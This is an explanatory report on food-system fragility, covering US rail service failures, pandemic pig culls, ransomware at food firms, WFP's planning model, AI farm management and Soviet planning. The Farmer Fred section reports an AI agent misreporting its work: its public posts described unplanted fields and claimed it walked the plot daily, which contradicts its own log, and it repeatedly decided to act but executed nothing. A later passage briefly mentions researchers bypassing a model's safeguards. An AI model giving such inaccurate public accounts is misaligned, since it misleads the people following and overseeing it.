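Crew shortages caused by the staff cuts may also have done more harm than any particular scheduling method. Canadian National and Kansas City Southern adopted PSR but kept their US workforces level or slightly increased them between 2011 and 2021, and neither was among the four railroads that Oberman blamed for the worst service in 2022. BNSF, which did not report using PSR but had cut its staff by 9 percent, was one of the four. Seven railroads with different territories are too few to settle the question.

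### Full elevators and empty feed mills

In March 2022 the National Grain and Feed Association (NGFA 2022), which represents US grain and feed companies, complained to the Surface Transportation Board about rail service from Union Pacific, BNSF and Norfolk Southern. Loaded trains were not leaving, so grain elevators were full and could not buy from farmers, while mills had run out of grain. One company had spent an extra $3 million on rail freight in a month to keep animals fed. Another had stopped selling feed while its loaded train stood for seven days without a crew.

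Landus Cooperative, which buys from 7,000 farmers across Iowa, turned away loads of corn and soybeans while its elevators waited 20 days for railroads to collect loaded cars, according to FX Empire's *Labor issues idle trains, leave U.S. grain and food stranded*.

The board held an emergency hearing that April. In *Prepared Written Statement*, Deputy Agriculture Secretary Bronaugh (2022) reported that unfilled orders for grain cars were the highest on record. Shippers were bidding against one another for guaranteed service, which could add 50 to 100 percent to the cost of moving grain. Some livestock producers were so close to running out of feed that they were preparing to kill their animals.

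Unfilled orders for grain cars rose from 93,000 in the first quarter of 2021 to 137,000 in the first quarter of 2022, and the number at least 11 days overdue roughly doubled, according to American Farm Bureau Federation figures in the transcript of the Surface Transportation Board's *Urgent Issues in Freight Rail Service* (2022). More grain was not the reason, since railroads loaded a fairly normal number of grain cars in early 2022. Feed & Grain's *NGFA testifies on rail service issues in grain industry* reports that the National Grain and Feed Association put its industry's losses for the quarter at more than $100 million. That estimate came from companies seeking tougher regulation, but the order figures support their complaint about rail service.

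Railroad fees made the problem worse. A shipper who takes more than about a day to load a train pays the railroad a penalty called demurrage, but the railroad pays nothing if it leaves the loaded train standing for ten days. Bronaugh argued that railroads therefore kept the savings from a small workforce while shippers, farmers and the public paid for the delays. The operating ratio gave managers no reason to count these external costs.

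### Corn for Foster Farms

Foster Farms, a California poultry company, relies on Union Pacific to bring corn from the Midwest in 100-car trains. The corn feeds millions of chickens and hundreds of thousands of cattle. Deliveries began to fail in February 2022, and on 15 June the company asked the board for an emergency order. Union Pacific admitted the next day that its service had been inadequate.

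On 17 June 2022, the Surface Transportation Board ordered Union Pacific to run four corn trains for Foster Poultry Farms on the schedule the railroad had just promised (*Foster Poultry Farms*, 2022). Two of the trains were still empty and on their way to collect corn. It was the board's first emergency service order in more than ten years. By July, Union Pacific was delivering more corn than Foster's two sites could handle, so the board refused to extend the order (Stephens, 2022, *Regulators deny California poultry producer’s request for extension of Union Pacific emergency*).

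The improvement did not last. By then Foster Farms needed at least nine loaded trains a month for three sites, and on 29 December it told the board that only four had arrived that month. It had stopped feeding dairy cattle to save corn for the chickens, which starve sooner, and expected this to help only until 7 January. Union Pacific blamed extreme winter weather and said five loaded trains would arrive within days. In a second *Foster Poultry Farms* decision (2022), the board ordered the railroad to deliver them. One member, Michelle Schultz, dissented in part because the railroad had already made a public commitment and the board had cited no legal authority.

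In February 2023 the board denied the second petition as moot but required weekly reports until mid-May (Luczak, 2023, *STB Rejects Foster Farms’ Emergency Service Order Request*).

The two orders required Union Pacific to keep its own promises but not to hire any crews. In June the railroad had also agreed to give Foster Farms' trains priority for crews and locomotives. That was reasonable when animals were close to starving, but while crews are short, giving one customer priority makes another wait longer.

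### The railroads' defence

The railroads said PSR was meant to make service more efficient and reliable, and they blamed the crisis mainly on a shortage of crews. They had furloughed workers when freight collapsed in early 2020 and then struggled to rehire them in an unusually tight labour market. *STB seeks ways to quickly ease railroad service problems* (Stephens, 2022) reports shippers and unions replied that PSR had gutted the network's capacity.

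GAO did not settle the dispute. Board officials told GAO's auditors that PSR's effect on service was unclear. Detailed weekly data on train speeds and delays began only in 2017, after several railroads had already adopted the strategy.

But the railroads helped to create the labour shortage, so it is a weak excuse. Oberman pointed out that many of their customers, including grain and chemical companies, had kept their workers in 2020 and temporarily accepted lower profits. Train crews need months of training, so a railroad can lay them off much faster than it can replace them. Between April and September 2022, the four biggest railroads added only 420 active train crew members, less than 1 percent more.

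Union Pacific coped by declaring embargoes, under which it refused to carry a customer's freight for a period of days. It declared five for congestion in 2017 and 868 in the first nine months of 2022. Hedlund (2024), then the board's vice chair, recalled in a speech that the board held a hearing on the practice in December 2022. Oberman's claim that poor service cost the economy $197 billion in two years is much less reliable than these counts, because the figure is scaled down from the industry's own guess about the cost of a complete rail shutdown.

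### What the board has required since

In May 2022 the Surface Transportation Board ordered the four railroads to file recovery plans and report on their hiring, and service improved over the following year. In January 2024 the board adopted a rule that updated the procedure for emergency orders like those for Foster Farms (Surface Transportation Board, 2024).

A stronger rule, announced in the Surface Transportation Board's *STB Adopts Final Rule For Reciprocal Switching* (2024), let shippers with poor service ask for access to a second railroad. Under reciprocal switching, the first railroad hands the shipper's cars to a competitor for a fee. In July 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit struck the rule down, finding that the board had exceeded its authority, though railroads still had to report on their service every week (Stephens, 2025, *Federal court vacates STB's reciprocal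 switching rule that took aim at inadequate service*).

The Surface Transportation Board then tried another approach, proposing in January 2026 to repeal its 40-year-old restrictions on switching (*STB Proposes to Eliminate Barriers to Competition by Repealing Regulations at 49*, 2026). USDA (2026) backed the idea in March.

Since 8 July 2026 the large railroads have also had to report two new measures each week, which the Surface Transportation Board's *STB Streamlines and Strengthens Data Collection; Introduces Beta Version of Data Portal* (2026) defines:

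- the share of manifest shipments that arrive no later than 24 hours after the original estimate
- the share of planned local deliveries and pick-ups that the railroad completes in the planned time window.

The first measure covers only manifest trains, which mix cars from many customers, so it leaves out single-commodity unit trains like those for Foster Farms. A railroad can also improve its score on this measure by promising later arrivals. The second measure covers the part of the journey that grain shippers complained about most. Each railroad may calculate the figures in its own way, so they are better for tracking one railroad over time than for comparing several. A railroad that reports a bad week does not have to compensate its customers for the delay.

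The board closed the emergency proceedings from 2022 when it announced the measures. The next test may be the proposed merger of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, two of the railroads at the centre of the crisis. *Union Pacific-Norfolk Southern Expand Merger Shipper Protections* (St. James, 2026) reports that the railroads have offered customers three years of faster access to a competitor if the merger pushes service below set standards. In September 2026 the board declined to reject the merger outright, according to Progressive Railroading's *STB denies motions seeking summary denial of UP-NS merger*.

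### Pigs that could not wait

A pig that is ready for slaughter gains about two pounds a day, so farmers can't hold it for months as they can corn. A sow is pregnant for just under four months, and her piglets take about six more to reach a market weight of roughly 280 pounds, so by summer 2019 American farmers had already committed to the pigs that would be ready in April 2020. They usually fill and empty each barn in one batch, and new piglets are due soon after the last pigs leave. About 15 large plants, running close to capacity, slaughtered some 60 percent of the country's pigs.

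Full barns and busy slaughter plants lower the cost of each pig, as long as the plants stay open. In April 2020, COVID-19 spread among workers who stood close together on the cutting lines. Smithfield's plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, which produced about 5 percent of US pork, closed mid-month, and large plants in Minnesota and Iowa soon followed. By the end of April, the industry had lost around 40 percent of its slaughter capacity.

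Farmers coped for a while by changing the feed so that pigs grew more slowly, crowding barns and selling to small butchers. None of this worked for long, because plants build their lines for carcasses of a standard size and piglets kept arriving. Some farmers ended up killing healthy pigs with guns or gas, or by shutting off a barn's ventilation and adding heat and steam.

In May 2020 the National Pork Producers Council warned that farmers might have to kill up to 10 million pigs by September. The actual number was far lower because plants reopened sooner than the industry had feared. By 9 June, pork plants were running at about 95 percent of the previous year's level. No agency kept a complete count of the pigs killed, but documented killings number in the hundreds of thousands, and a single veterinary case study covers about 243,000.

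Keeping every plant open would have prevented the culling of pigs but put more workers at risk of COVID-19. At the Sioux Falls plant alone, nearly 1,300 workers caught it and four died.

### What slack would have cost

Suppose a region sends 100,000 pigs to slaughter each week, and its barns have room for one extra week's worth. A disease then closes half the region's slaughter capacity for four weeks.

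| Spare capacity at the plants | Backlog after four weeks | Pigs with no barn space | Weeks to clear the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190,000 | 90,000 | 20 |
| 20% | 160,000 | 60,000 | 5 |

The extra capacity greatly speeds up the recovery, but it saves only 30,000 pigs, worth $3.6 million at $120 each. If the capacity to slaughter one more pig a week costs $15 a week to maintain, capacity for 15,000 more costs $11.7 million a year. No meat company would pay that to protect itself against a closure that might happen once in a generation.

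Spare barns are a better buy. At $40 per place per year, room for another 90,000 pigs would also cost $3.6 million a year, but it would prevent all of the killing shown in the first row. Farmers would still lose money unless such closures happened about every three years.

These numbers are invented, but they show how each business could reasonably choose to run without spare capacity. They exclude the suffering of the animals, the distress of the people who killed them and the higher price of pork. Those harms might give a government reason to pay for some spare capacity. Splitting the industry into a larger number of smaller plants might not have been enough. Agricultural economists who modelled beef packing found that a less concentrated industry would have produced about as much during the pandemic as the actual industry did. Protecting workers earlier would probably have been cheaper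 than building spare plants, because it would have made closures less likely.

### One attack, many plants

The pork plants closed over several weeks as the virus spread, but a failure in shared software can stop all of a company's plants at once. Ransomware, which locks a company's data until the company pays, has done this to food firms several times.

JBS, the world's largest meat company, discovered a cyberattack on 30 May 2021 and shut down the affected systems. By 1 June it had stopped its Australian operations and all of its US beef plants, which handled roughly a fifth of the country's cattle. The attackers had not reached its backup servers, and every plant was fully running again by 3 June. JBS said it had lost less than one day's production. It still paid the attackers $11 million, after most plants had reopened, to guard against further trouble and data theft.

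In September 2021, as the harvest was starting, attackers demanded $5.9 million from NEW Cooperative, a farmer-owned grain company with about 60 locations in Iowa. While negotiating, the cooperative's representative claimed that its software supported 40 percent of US grain production and the feeding schedules of 11 million animals. This was a plea to the attackers, so it may well be exaggerated. The cooperative took its systems offline, and within days its staff had found other ways to receive grain and send out feed. How long the full repair took is less clear.

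United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main distributor for Whole Foods, supplies about 30,000 locations in North America. On 5 June 2025 it detected intruders and took its network down. Its warehouses still held food, but customers could not order electronically. Staff filled what orders they could by hand, and shelves emptied in some shops. Electronic ordering returned by mid-June, and the company had restored its core systems by 26 June. It estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million.

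JBS recovered quickly largely because its backups had survived and its central computer staff could restore many plants at once. Centralization spread the damage but also helped with the repair. The cattle could also wait a few days. If the shutdown had lasted a month, ranchers would have faced a milder version of what pig farmers went through in 2020, since cattle can go back to pasture or stay on a lighter diet more easily than pigs can.

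The other two companies kept grain and groceries moving with manual procedures, though more slowly. These procedures are a cheap backup, but staff have to practise them, and a firm that cuts its workforce to the number needed when the software is running may not have enough people to do the work by hand.

### A cost model that counts nutrition

The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food aid agency, also looks for the lowest cost. Its planning model, Optimus, is a mixed-integer linear program, which means a linear program in which some decisions have to be whole numbers or a plain yes or no. In simplified form:

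- choose how much of each food to buy, where to buy it and which route to send it by
- to minimize the cost of buying, moving and storing the food
- subject to the ration supplying enough energy, protein, fat, vitamins and minerals
- and to limits on what suppliers can sell and ports can handle.

The model can also compare food deliveries with giving people cash or vouchers. The nutritional requirements largely determine the result. Suppose a person needs 2,100 kilocalories and 52.5 grams of protein a day. Delivered rice costs 5 cents per 100 grams and supplies 360 kilocalories and 7 grams of protein. The same amount of lentils costs 9 cents and supplies 340 kilocalories and 24 grams of protein.

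| What the ration must supply | Rice | Lentils | Protein | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy only | 583 g | 0 g | 41 g | 29.2 cents |
| Energy and protein | 520 g | 67 g | 52.5 g | 32.0 cents |

If planners count only calories, the cheapest ration leaves people more than a fifth short of the protein they need. Adding a one-line protein requirement to the model corrects this for about 3 cents a day and lets planners see exactly what the protein costs.

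In Iraq, the model's developers reported that it cut the cost of the operation by 12 percent while supplying 98 percent of the nutritional targets. By 2021 WFP and its university partners put their total savings from analytics at more than $150 million, enough to support about two million people for a year. These are the developers' own estimates, but large savings are plausible because WFP departments had previously chosen the ration, the suppliers and the routes separately. Planners could see the 2 percent shortfall and accept or reject it, whereas the railroads' plans showed no such figure for the rail shippers of 2022.

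A model that minimizes cost within nutritional limits may still send all the food by the cheapest route, so a blocked port could cut off the whole supply. Planners who want a backup route have to add it to the model as a requirement. If they require a quarter of the food to travel by a second route that costs 20 percent more, transport costs rise by 5 percent, and part of the supply can still get through when the main route closes.

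## How well do AI systems manage farms today?

In late 2026, AI on farms mostly sorts data, answers questions and drives tractors, while people make most of the decisions. In the best-documented field test of AI as a manager, a 2024 contest in Nebraska, corn managed by a chatbot yielded more than average but used irrigation water less efficiently. Programs that learn by trial and error have achieved impressive results, but mainly in simulated fields and real greenhouses. In Iowa, an AI agent in charge of a small corn plot repeatedly noted through much of June 2026 that it had not answered a message from the person working there.

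### What AI controls in late 2026

*The first job AI found on farm?* (Morrison, 2026) reports that Catalyst Farming, a partnership of four large UK farms covering 7,500 hectares, uses AI mainly to extract figures from many sources and put them into a common format. The farmers hope it will become a virtual adviser, but their data are still in separate systems that are hard to combine.

Some farmers already ask AI for advice. Nebraska Farm Bureau's *AI Decision Making in Agriculture* (2026) cites a survey of 166 farmers in which 48 percent used AI tools at least weekly to help make decisions, though 45 percent were not comfortable using AI. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sample was small and the survey was run by a marketing firm and a market research firm. The Packer's *Farmers Don't Use AI for Answers* describes prominent American growers who consult chatbots every day,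 including a Colorado farmer who uses ChatGPT more than any other app on his phone.

Automation has gone furthest in driving. In spring 2026, Quint Pottinger, who grows 2,000 acres of crops in Kentucky, became the first US farmer to plant an entire crop without a driver, according to *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026). At about 5:30 each morning, a text message woke the tractor's computer. By six he had checked the cameras and started the tractor, which planted until around midnight. A person still drove the combine at harvest.

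Pottinger turned to automation to cut costs after three years of drought. A farmer who pays a driver by the hour wants a wide, fast machine, which is expensive, but a driverless tractor can be smaller and work longer. Pottinger's planter has eight rows. If they are 30 inches apart and the tractor travels at 5 miles an hour, it covers about 12 acres an hour. Even if refilling and turning take a third of an 18-hour day, it could plant 2,000 acres in about two weeks.

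Other driverless systems are at different stages. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes a kit from the machinery maker Agco that plans and carries out simple field tasks with little human input. The company Sabanto has extended its driverless planting to work with another planter control system, according to *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (High Plains Journal, 2026). Kubota's driverless orchard tractors are still in a pilot programme (Martin, 2026, *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program*).

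Language models have also run closed loops on a tiny scale. AutonCorp's *100 days* documents a hobby project in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, looked after one indoor tomato plant from November 2025 to March 2026. The plant produced six to eight tomatoes, but the project had no human-tended plant for comparison.

Very little of this is centralized. Each farm chooses its own tools and can stop using them, and no single system controls what these farms grow. But many of them rely on the same few chatbots, satellite signals and equipment makers, so a single fault could still affect many farms at once.

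### How a program learns to run a field

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to favour actions that score higher. A real maize field gives only one result a year, which is far too slow, so researchers use a simulator. A common one is DSSAT, a crop model that calculates each day's growth from the weather, the soil and the farmer's actions.

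Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, trained an agent to irrigate and fertilize simulated maize in Florida and in Zaragoza, Spain. The training had four main parts:

- **Simulator:** DSSAT runs a season of up to 200 days, with one decision a day.
- **State:** the agent receives 25 numbers describing the date, weather, soil, crop and the water and nitrogen applied so far.
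- **Action:** it chooses 0, 6, 12, 18 or 24 millimetres of irrigation and 0, 40, 80, 120 or 160 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare.
- **Reward:** it pays for inputs on the day it uses them and earns money from the grain at harvest.

Over a whole season, the reward per hectare adds up to

- R = 0.158Y − 0.79N − 1.10W − kL

where Y is the grain in kilograms, N the nitrogen applied in kilograms, W the irrigation in millimetres and L the nitrate that leaches out of the soil. The first three weights are in dollars, and k is the penalty for each kilogram of leaching.

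In the Florida runs, the agent scored about −500 at first, because it spent heavily on inputs that did little for the crop. After 800 simulated seasons it scored about 1,200, and after 2,000 about 1,480. The whole process took roughly four hours on one powerful chip.

In the Zaragoza simulations, the agent scored 1,274 and a fixed schedule of water and fertilizer scored 712. The agent scored higher because it spent less on inputs, even though the schedule produced slightly more grain. But a fixed schedule is a weak baseline, since a competent farmer adjusts to the weather.

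### What happens when leaching costs nothing

Suppose that during a wet spell another 40 kilograms of nitrogen would add 250 kilograms of grain and send 15 kilograms of nitrate into the groundwater. The grain is worth $39.50 and the fertilizer costs $31.60, so the agent's choice depends on k.

| Penalty per kg leached (k) | Change in reward | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$7.90 | Apply the nitrogen |
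| $0.50 | +$0.40 | Apply it |
| $1.00 | −$7.10 | Hold back |
| $18.54 | −$270.20 | Hold back |

The last row uses the price that Palmero and colleagues put on leached nitrogen.

With k at zero, the agent still has some incentive to avoid leaching, because losing nitrogen wastes money. But it has no incentive to give up any profit to prevent leaching, so it should aim for the profit-maximizing nitrogen rate, as in the earlier maize example. If rain washes nitrogen out of the soil, the agent has an incentive to replace it whenever the extra grain would pay for the fertilizer.

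Yang includes the leaching term in the formula but gives no value for its weight and reports no leaching results. The published averages suggest that the Florida score included no leaching penalty. The agent's 12,449 kilograms of grain were worth $1,967. Subtracting $158 for the 200 kilograms of nitrogen implied by its efficiency figure, and $327 for 298 millimetres of water, leaves $1,482, which is the score Yang reports. A penalty may still have applied during training.

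The same figures show that the agent gained little from its extra water. It used 138 millimetres more than the best earlier program and grew 968 kilograms more grain, but the grain was worth $153 and the water cost $152. That $1 gain still rewards the agent for using the extra water, even where it comes from a shrinking river.

The cotton agent in *NDRL* (Xu and He, 2025) has a different reward, based on yield. It includes bonuses for giving more water or nitrogen when the crop is short of them and penalties for giving more when it isn't. The agent also loses 5,370 points if its total reaches the 537 millimetres of water or 250 kilograms of nitrogen used in a comparison field in Xinjiang, in western China. This penalty works much like a constraint and limits the possible pollution, but the reward has no leaching term, so below those limits it doesn't directly discourage groundwater pollution.

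Xu and He report that simulated yield in 2024 was 4.7 percent higher with the agent than with the best alternative, while yield per kilogram of nitrogen was 1.0 percent higher. If both comparisons use the same alternative, the agent applied almost 4 percent more nitrogen than that alternative did. Nitrogen efficiency can therefore improve even as more nitrogen enters the environment.

### From simulated plants to real ones

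An agent that does well in a simulator may do worse in a field, where thermometers drift and rain gauges clog. Yang tested this by giving trained agents inaccurate readings. Temperature errors of 2 °C lowered the score of an agent trained only on perfect data by 11.9 percent, and errors in both temperature and rainfall lowered it by 20 percent. An agent trained with noisy readings lost only 5.6 percent in the same test.

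These tests covered only errors in measurement. The simulated maize grew exactly as DSSAT predicted, whereas real maize may respond differently or suffer from hail, insects or a blocked nozzle. Yang acknowledges that field trials are essential before anyone uses such an agent. The paper also contains some careless arithmetic, such as describing three failures in five training runs as a 23 percent failure rate, so its exact percentages may be unreliable.

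Greenhouses make it easier to move from simulation to real plants because the grower controls the heat, light, carbon dioxide and water. In 2018 Wageningen University in the Netherlands invited five teams to grow cucumbers remotely for four months. Each team's software set the climate and irrigation in its own 96-square-metre compartment, while Dutch growers ran another by hand. Only one team, led by Microsoft researchers, made a higher net profit than the growers.

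In a second, six-month contest to grow cherry tomatoes, the winning team again beat the growers. Staff on site still pruned the plants and picked the tomatoes, and people on each team could adjust their software during the contest. Each team had only one compartment, so a small difference in profit could have come from the plants or the glasshouse instead of the algorithm. For the third contest, with lettuce, the organizers required the software to run without human intervention.

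The Chinese technology company Tencent has stronger evidence that training in a simulator can carry over to real crops. Its researchers built a simulator from greenhouse data, used it to choose settings for real tomato greenhouses, and updated the plan as new measurements came in. They reported growing about 10 percent more tomatoes than expert growers and making 93 percent more profit. A small increase in yield can raise profit this much when margins are thin. If a greenhouse spends $90 to grow $100 worth of tomatoes, selling another $10 worth at the same cost doubles its profit.

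None of these systems managed an open field, where the operator cannot control the temperature or stop the rain. Their success is good evidence that AI can manage greenhouses, but much weaker evidence that it can manage a river basin or a grain belt.

### ChatGPT in a Nebraska corn contest

Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS), a University of Nebraska programme, runs contests in which teams manage small plots in the same field. In 2024 a university research group let OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-4o) make many of the decisions for an entry in the irrigated corn contest at North Platte. ChatGPT chose which seed to plant, when to kill the cover crop, how much to irrigate, and what fertilizer and pesticide to apply.

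The researchers gave ChatGPT soil tests, records of earlier teams' decisions, weather and soil moisture readings, and the organizers' emails asking for each decision. ChatGPT recommended what to do, the researchers occasionally adjusted its recommendations, and contest staff did the physical work. It was therefore an advisory system, although it advised on most of the season's farming decisions. It did not decide when to sell the grain.

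Each team had three randomly placed plots totaling less than half an acre. The organizers calculated costs and revenue as though the team ran a 3,000-acre farm. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (Walters, 2026) summarizes the results for ChatGPT, and the research group has published two of ChatGPT's ranks.

| Measure | ChatGPT's result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Yield | 8th of 31, and statistically above the average of the farmers' plots |
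| Extra grain per pound of nitrogen | 13th of 31 |
| Extra grain per inch of irrigation | Below average |
| Profit | Limited, with no published rank |

The official results, in TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report*, do not identify the ChatGPT entry, but Farm 20 fits all the published details. It ranked eighth in yield (counting the university's benchmark plot) and thirteenth in nitrogen efficiency, and was below average in irrigation efficiency. This is only an inference, because the results leave out five research entries. If it is correct, ChatGPT's plot made $10 an acre, ranking 14th of 32 for profit.

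| Entry | Yield (bushels/acre) | Nitrogen (lb/acre) | Irrigation (inches) | Price per bushel | Cost per acre | Profit per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm 20, probably ChatGPT | 277.8 | 210 | 11.2 | $4.03 | $1,108 | $10 |
| Farm 19 | 276.1 | 140 | 6.6 | $4.09 | $1,040 | $89 |
| Farm 16, most efficient | 285.3 | 110 | 7.8 | $4.09 | $1,033 | $134 |
| Farm 6, most profitable | 294.1 | 192 | 9.0 | $4.28 | $1,081 | $178 |

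Walters attributes the limited profit to simple grain marketing, which was not ChatGPT's responsibility. The table partly supports this. If Farm 20 had sold its grain at Farm 6's price, it would have earned about $69 more an acre. But it also spent $68 more than Farm 19 and grew less than 2 extra bushels. It used 50 percent more nitrogen and 70 percent more water than Farm 19. It also sprayed an insecticide, which the organizers later judged to have brought no team any economic benefit that season.

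Part of the explanation may be that ChatGPT lacked relevant information. Walters lists irrigation costs, live weather forecasts and differences within the field among the gaps that caused problems. Without the cost of water, an adviser can't tell when another inch of irrigation would cost more than it earns.

The result comes from one entry in one field in one season. The entries that came fifth to tenth in yield were within 5 bushels of each other, so a slightly different summer could easily have moved ChatGPT several places. The trial does show that a general-purpose chatbot with no special training in farming could give workable advice through a whole season and compete with experienced growers on yield. GPT-4o is several generations old by late 2026, so its rank is a poor guide to what current models could do.

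### A better-informed entry in 2025

Nipuna Chamara, a biological systems engineer at the university who took part in the 2024 trial, used AI to compete again in 2025. According to Farms.com's *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026), the AI now had live weather and market data and could draw on results from past contests. The team regularly uploaded new reports and asked specific questions. This time the AI also gave marketing advice. It suggested locking in corn prices early because new tariffs were unsettling the market, which helped the team's profits.

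Farms.com reports that Chamara's team took first place for yield in the irrigated corn contest at Mead, in eastern Nebraska. But the official list of winners in Nebraska Extension's *Top Farm Management Strategies Recognized at Ninth Annual TAPS Awards* (2026) names a team of six other people. Both accounts could be correct if the organizers treated Chamara's entry as non-competing in 2025, as they did the university's own benchmark plot at North Platte in 2024. That plot had the highest yield, but the award went to the best competing team.

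Even a confirmed win would not show how much the AI had improved. The 2025 contest was on a different site, and TAPS's *2025 Sprinkler Irrigated Corn Farm Management Competition* describes plans for about 30 teams with four plots each. The people questioning the AI also had another year of experience. A fairer test would give several teams the same data, let only some of them use AI, and repeat the contest over several seasons.

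### Farmer Fred's unanswered message

Farmer Fred is an AI agent built on Claude. In 2026 it took charge of a 10,000-square-foot corn plot (about a quarter of an acre) in Iowa as a public test of whether AI could grow corn. A field operator does the physical work. Every six hours, a program checks the weather, emails and pending tasks, normally prompts Claude for a decision, and records the decision in a public log.

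The operator finished planting on 22 May and emailed to say so and ask about the monitoring equipment. Between 4 and 15 June, the agent repeatedly recorded this message as its top priority. It called the lack of a reply urgent, then a "coordination failure", and twice decided to escalate the matter to a governance council. Yet its full entries from this period end with "Executed: none" or list no actions.

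Waiting for permission doesn't explain all of this, because the agent marked most of its proposed actions as needing no approval. Faults in the surrounding software probably contributed. Three entries contain a decision but no reasons or actions, which suggests that the program failed to read Claude's whole answer. At other times, the program found that nothing had changed in six hours and skipped the call to Claude to save money, so the continuing lack of a reply led to further inaction.

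The agent also lost track of time. On 12 June it put the delay at more than five days, then six, seven and eight, adding a day at each check even though the checks were six hours apart. The subject line it quoted never changed, so it may have been counting the same email repeatedly, although the operator could also have resent it.

Meanwhile, the agent's posts on social media described a farm where planting had not begun.

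| Date | In the agent's log | In its public post |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | The operator had finished planting on 22 May | Planting weather had finally arrived |
| 12 June | The corn was three weeks past planting | The seeds were still in the agent's truck |
| 14 June | The growing season was under way | Pasture was about to become a corn field |

On 12 June the two entries were about eleven seconds apart. In the post, the agent also wrote that it had walked the plot every morning, which software cannot do. It gave the soil temperature as 55°F, four days after reporting 65°F, and wrote that the corn needed a little more warmth. Perhaps the program that wrote the posts did not have access to the project's current state. Anyone who followed the farm only through its posts would have been badly misinformed.

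The agent failed to act on its decisions, and nobody stepped in when the same decision came up dozens of times. Agricultural knowledge had little to do with these failures, since the agent correctly identified the need to monitor young corn and the next step to take. The failures probably did little damage on a quarter-acre of corn, but a district could lose its crop if a system that opens irrigation gates had the same fault.

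Judging all farm agents by one experimental project would be unfair, especially since it is unclear which Claude model the project used and someone may have answered the operator outside the logged system. The agent had set a harvest target of 8 August, but no harvest report has been found, so we don't know whether Farmer Fred grew any corn.

### When a supplier withdraws a model

In the same weeks, Anthropic suddenly disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using the models, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

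The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same ones, but complied. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, 19 days after the order (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

Few farms could have depended on these models, because Anthropic had released them only three days before the order. Its other models stayed available, and the Farmer Fred agent was presumably using one of them, because its log has no gap.

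The effect of such a withdrawal would depend on what the AI controls. A farmer who uses a chatbot for advice could switch to another the same day, and a driverless tractor that runs its own software could keep planting. But if irrigation software needs the missing model to decide when to water, 19 days without it in June is long enough to ruin a crop. Farms can protect themselves with a second model, or with simple local rules that take over when the connection fails, as long as they test the backup beforehand. A replacement model may respond differently to the same instructions, so if thousands of farms switch to it on the same night, they could all have the same problem at once.

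Farms outside the United States face an additional risk. The order targeted foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably, American farms could have kept the models while foreign farms lost them. A country that ran its irrigation on a single American model would depend on US export policy as well as on the model's supplier.

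## Is central control the cause, or the goal it was given?

In most of the cases so far, a central authority used a computed procedure to impose a written goal, so it is hard to tell whether the authority, the procedure or the goal did the damage. An experiment would change one and hold the others fixed, but the historical comparisons available are rougher. Soviet planners controlled cotton growing from the centre with hardly any optimization, and American farmers drained an aquifer with no planner in charge. In one Kansas district, farmers then accepted a binding limit on pumping while their neighbours went on as before.

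### How Soviet planners balanced an economy

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, decided each year how much of thousands of goods the country would make and who would get them. Linz, in *Material Balances*, describes the procedure. Gosplan sent output targets down to the enterprises, and the enterprises replied with lists of the inputs they would need. Planners then adjusted the quantities until, for each good,

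- production + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports.

Checking the water balance is bookkeeping rather than optimization, because many plans satisfy the equation and it doesn't rank them. In the cotton district, growing only cotton and the half-and-half plan both use exactly 400 units of water, but the half-and-half plan earns $5,000 more.

The targets also gave managers reasons to mislead Gosplan. Planners set them high relative to what an enterprise could produce and paid bonuses of up to 60 percent of the monthly wage for meeting them. Managers therefore understated their capacity and ordered more inputs than they needed.

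### Kantorovich's price for water

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already found a way to compare such plans. In 1937 engineers from the Plywood Trust asked him how to divide work among their machines to get the most peeled wood in fixed proportions. By 1939 he had an early form of linear programming. It relied on "resolving multipliers", which act as shadow prices, as Gardner (1990) explains with a small example in *L. V. Kantorovich*. One machine can peel 10 units of either of two woods. Another can peel 20 units of the first wood or 40 of the second. If the factory wants equal amounts, the best plan yields 20 units of each. The first wood is then worth twice as much as the second, because the second machine gives up two units of the second wood for each extra unit of the first.

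Applied to farming, the same method put a price on land, water and forests, which planners had treated as free. Kantorovich wrote to Gosplan proposing that it reform its prices, but without success. Official doctrine held that labour was the source of all value, so a price on water itself looked like capitalist economics. *Programming the USSR*, a history of his career, describes how his hope of planning the whole economy this way brought him into conflict with the established Marxist economists. Gosplan's staff also doubted that anyone could collect enough information or do the calculations.

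Even a successful use of Kantorovich's method could cause trouble. A railway-car factory in Leningrad used it to halve its scrap metal, which left nearby steel plants short of scrap. Party officials summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy, but the military rescued him because it needed him for its atomic programme. When he shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1975, officials were still using explicit programming methods mostly for transport and similar problems.

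His prices might have discouraged farms from wasting water, but they would probably not have saved the Aral Sea. Like the shadow price in the cotton district, they would have left out the value of water that stayed in the river. An optimizer would also have relied on the managers' false reports. Computers can now solve linear programs with millions of variables, which resolves Gosplan's doubt about the arithmetic, but this does not correct false reports.

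### What planners knew about the Aral Sea

The Aral Sea was the world's fourth-largest lake by area in 1960. It has no outlet, and the Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers supplied almost all the water that kept it from drying up. Soviet planners preparing a major expansion of irrigation in the 1950s and 1960s predicted that the sea would shrink substantially. *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (Micklin, 1988) reports that a number of experts thought the shrinkage worthwhile, because a cubic metre of river water would earn far more on the fields than in the sea.

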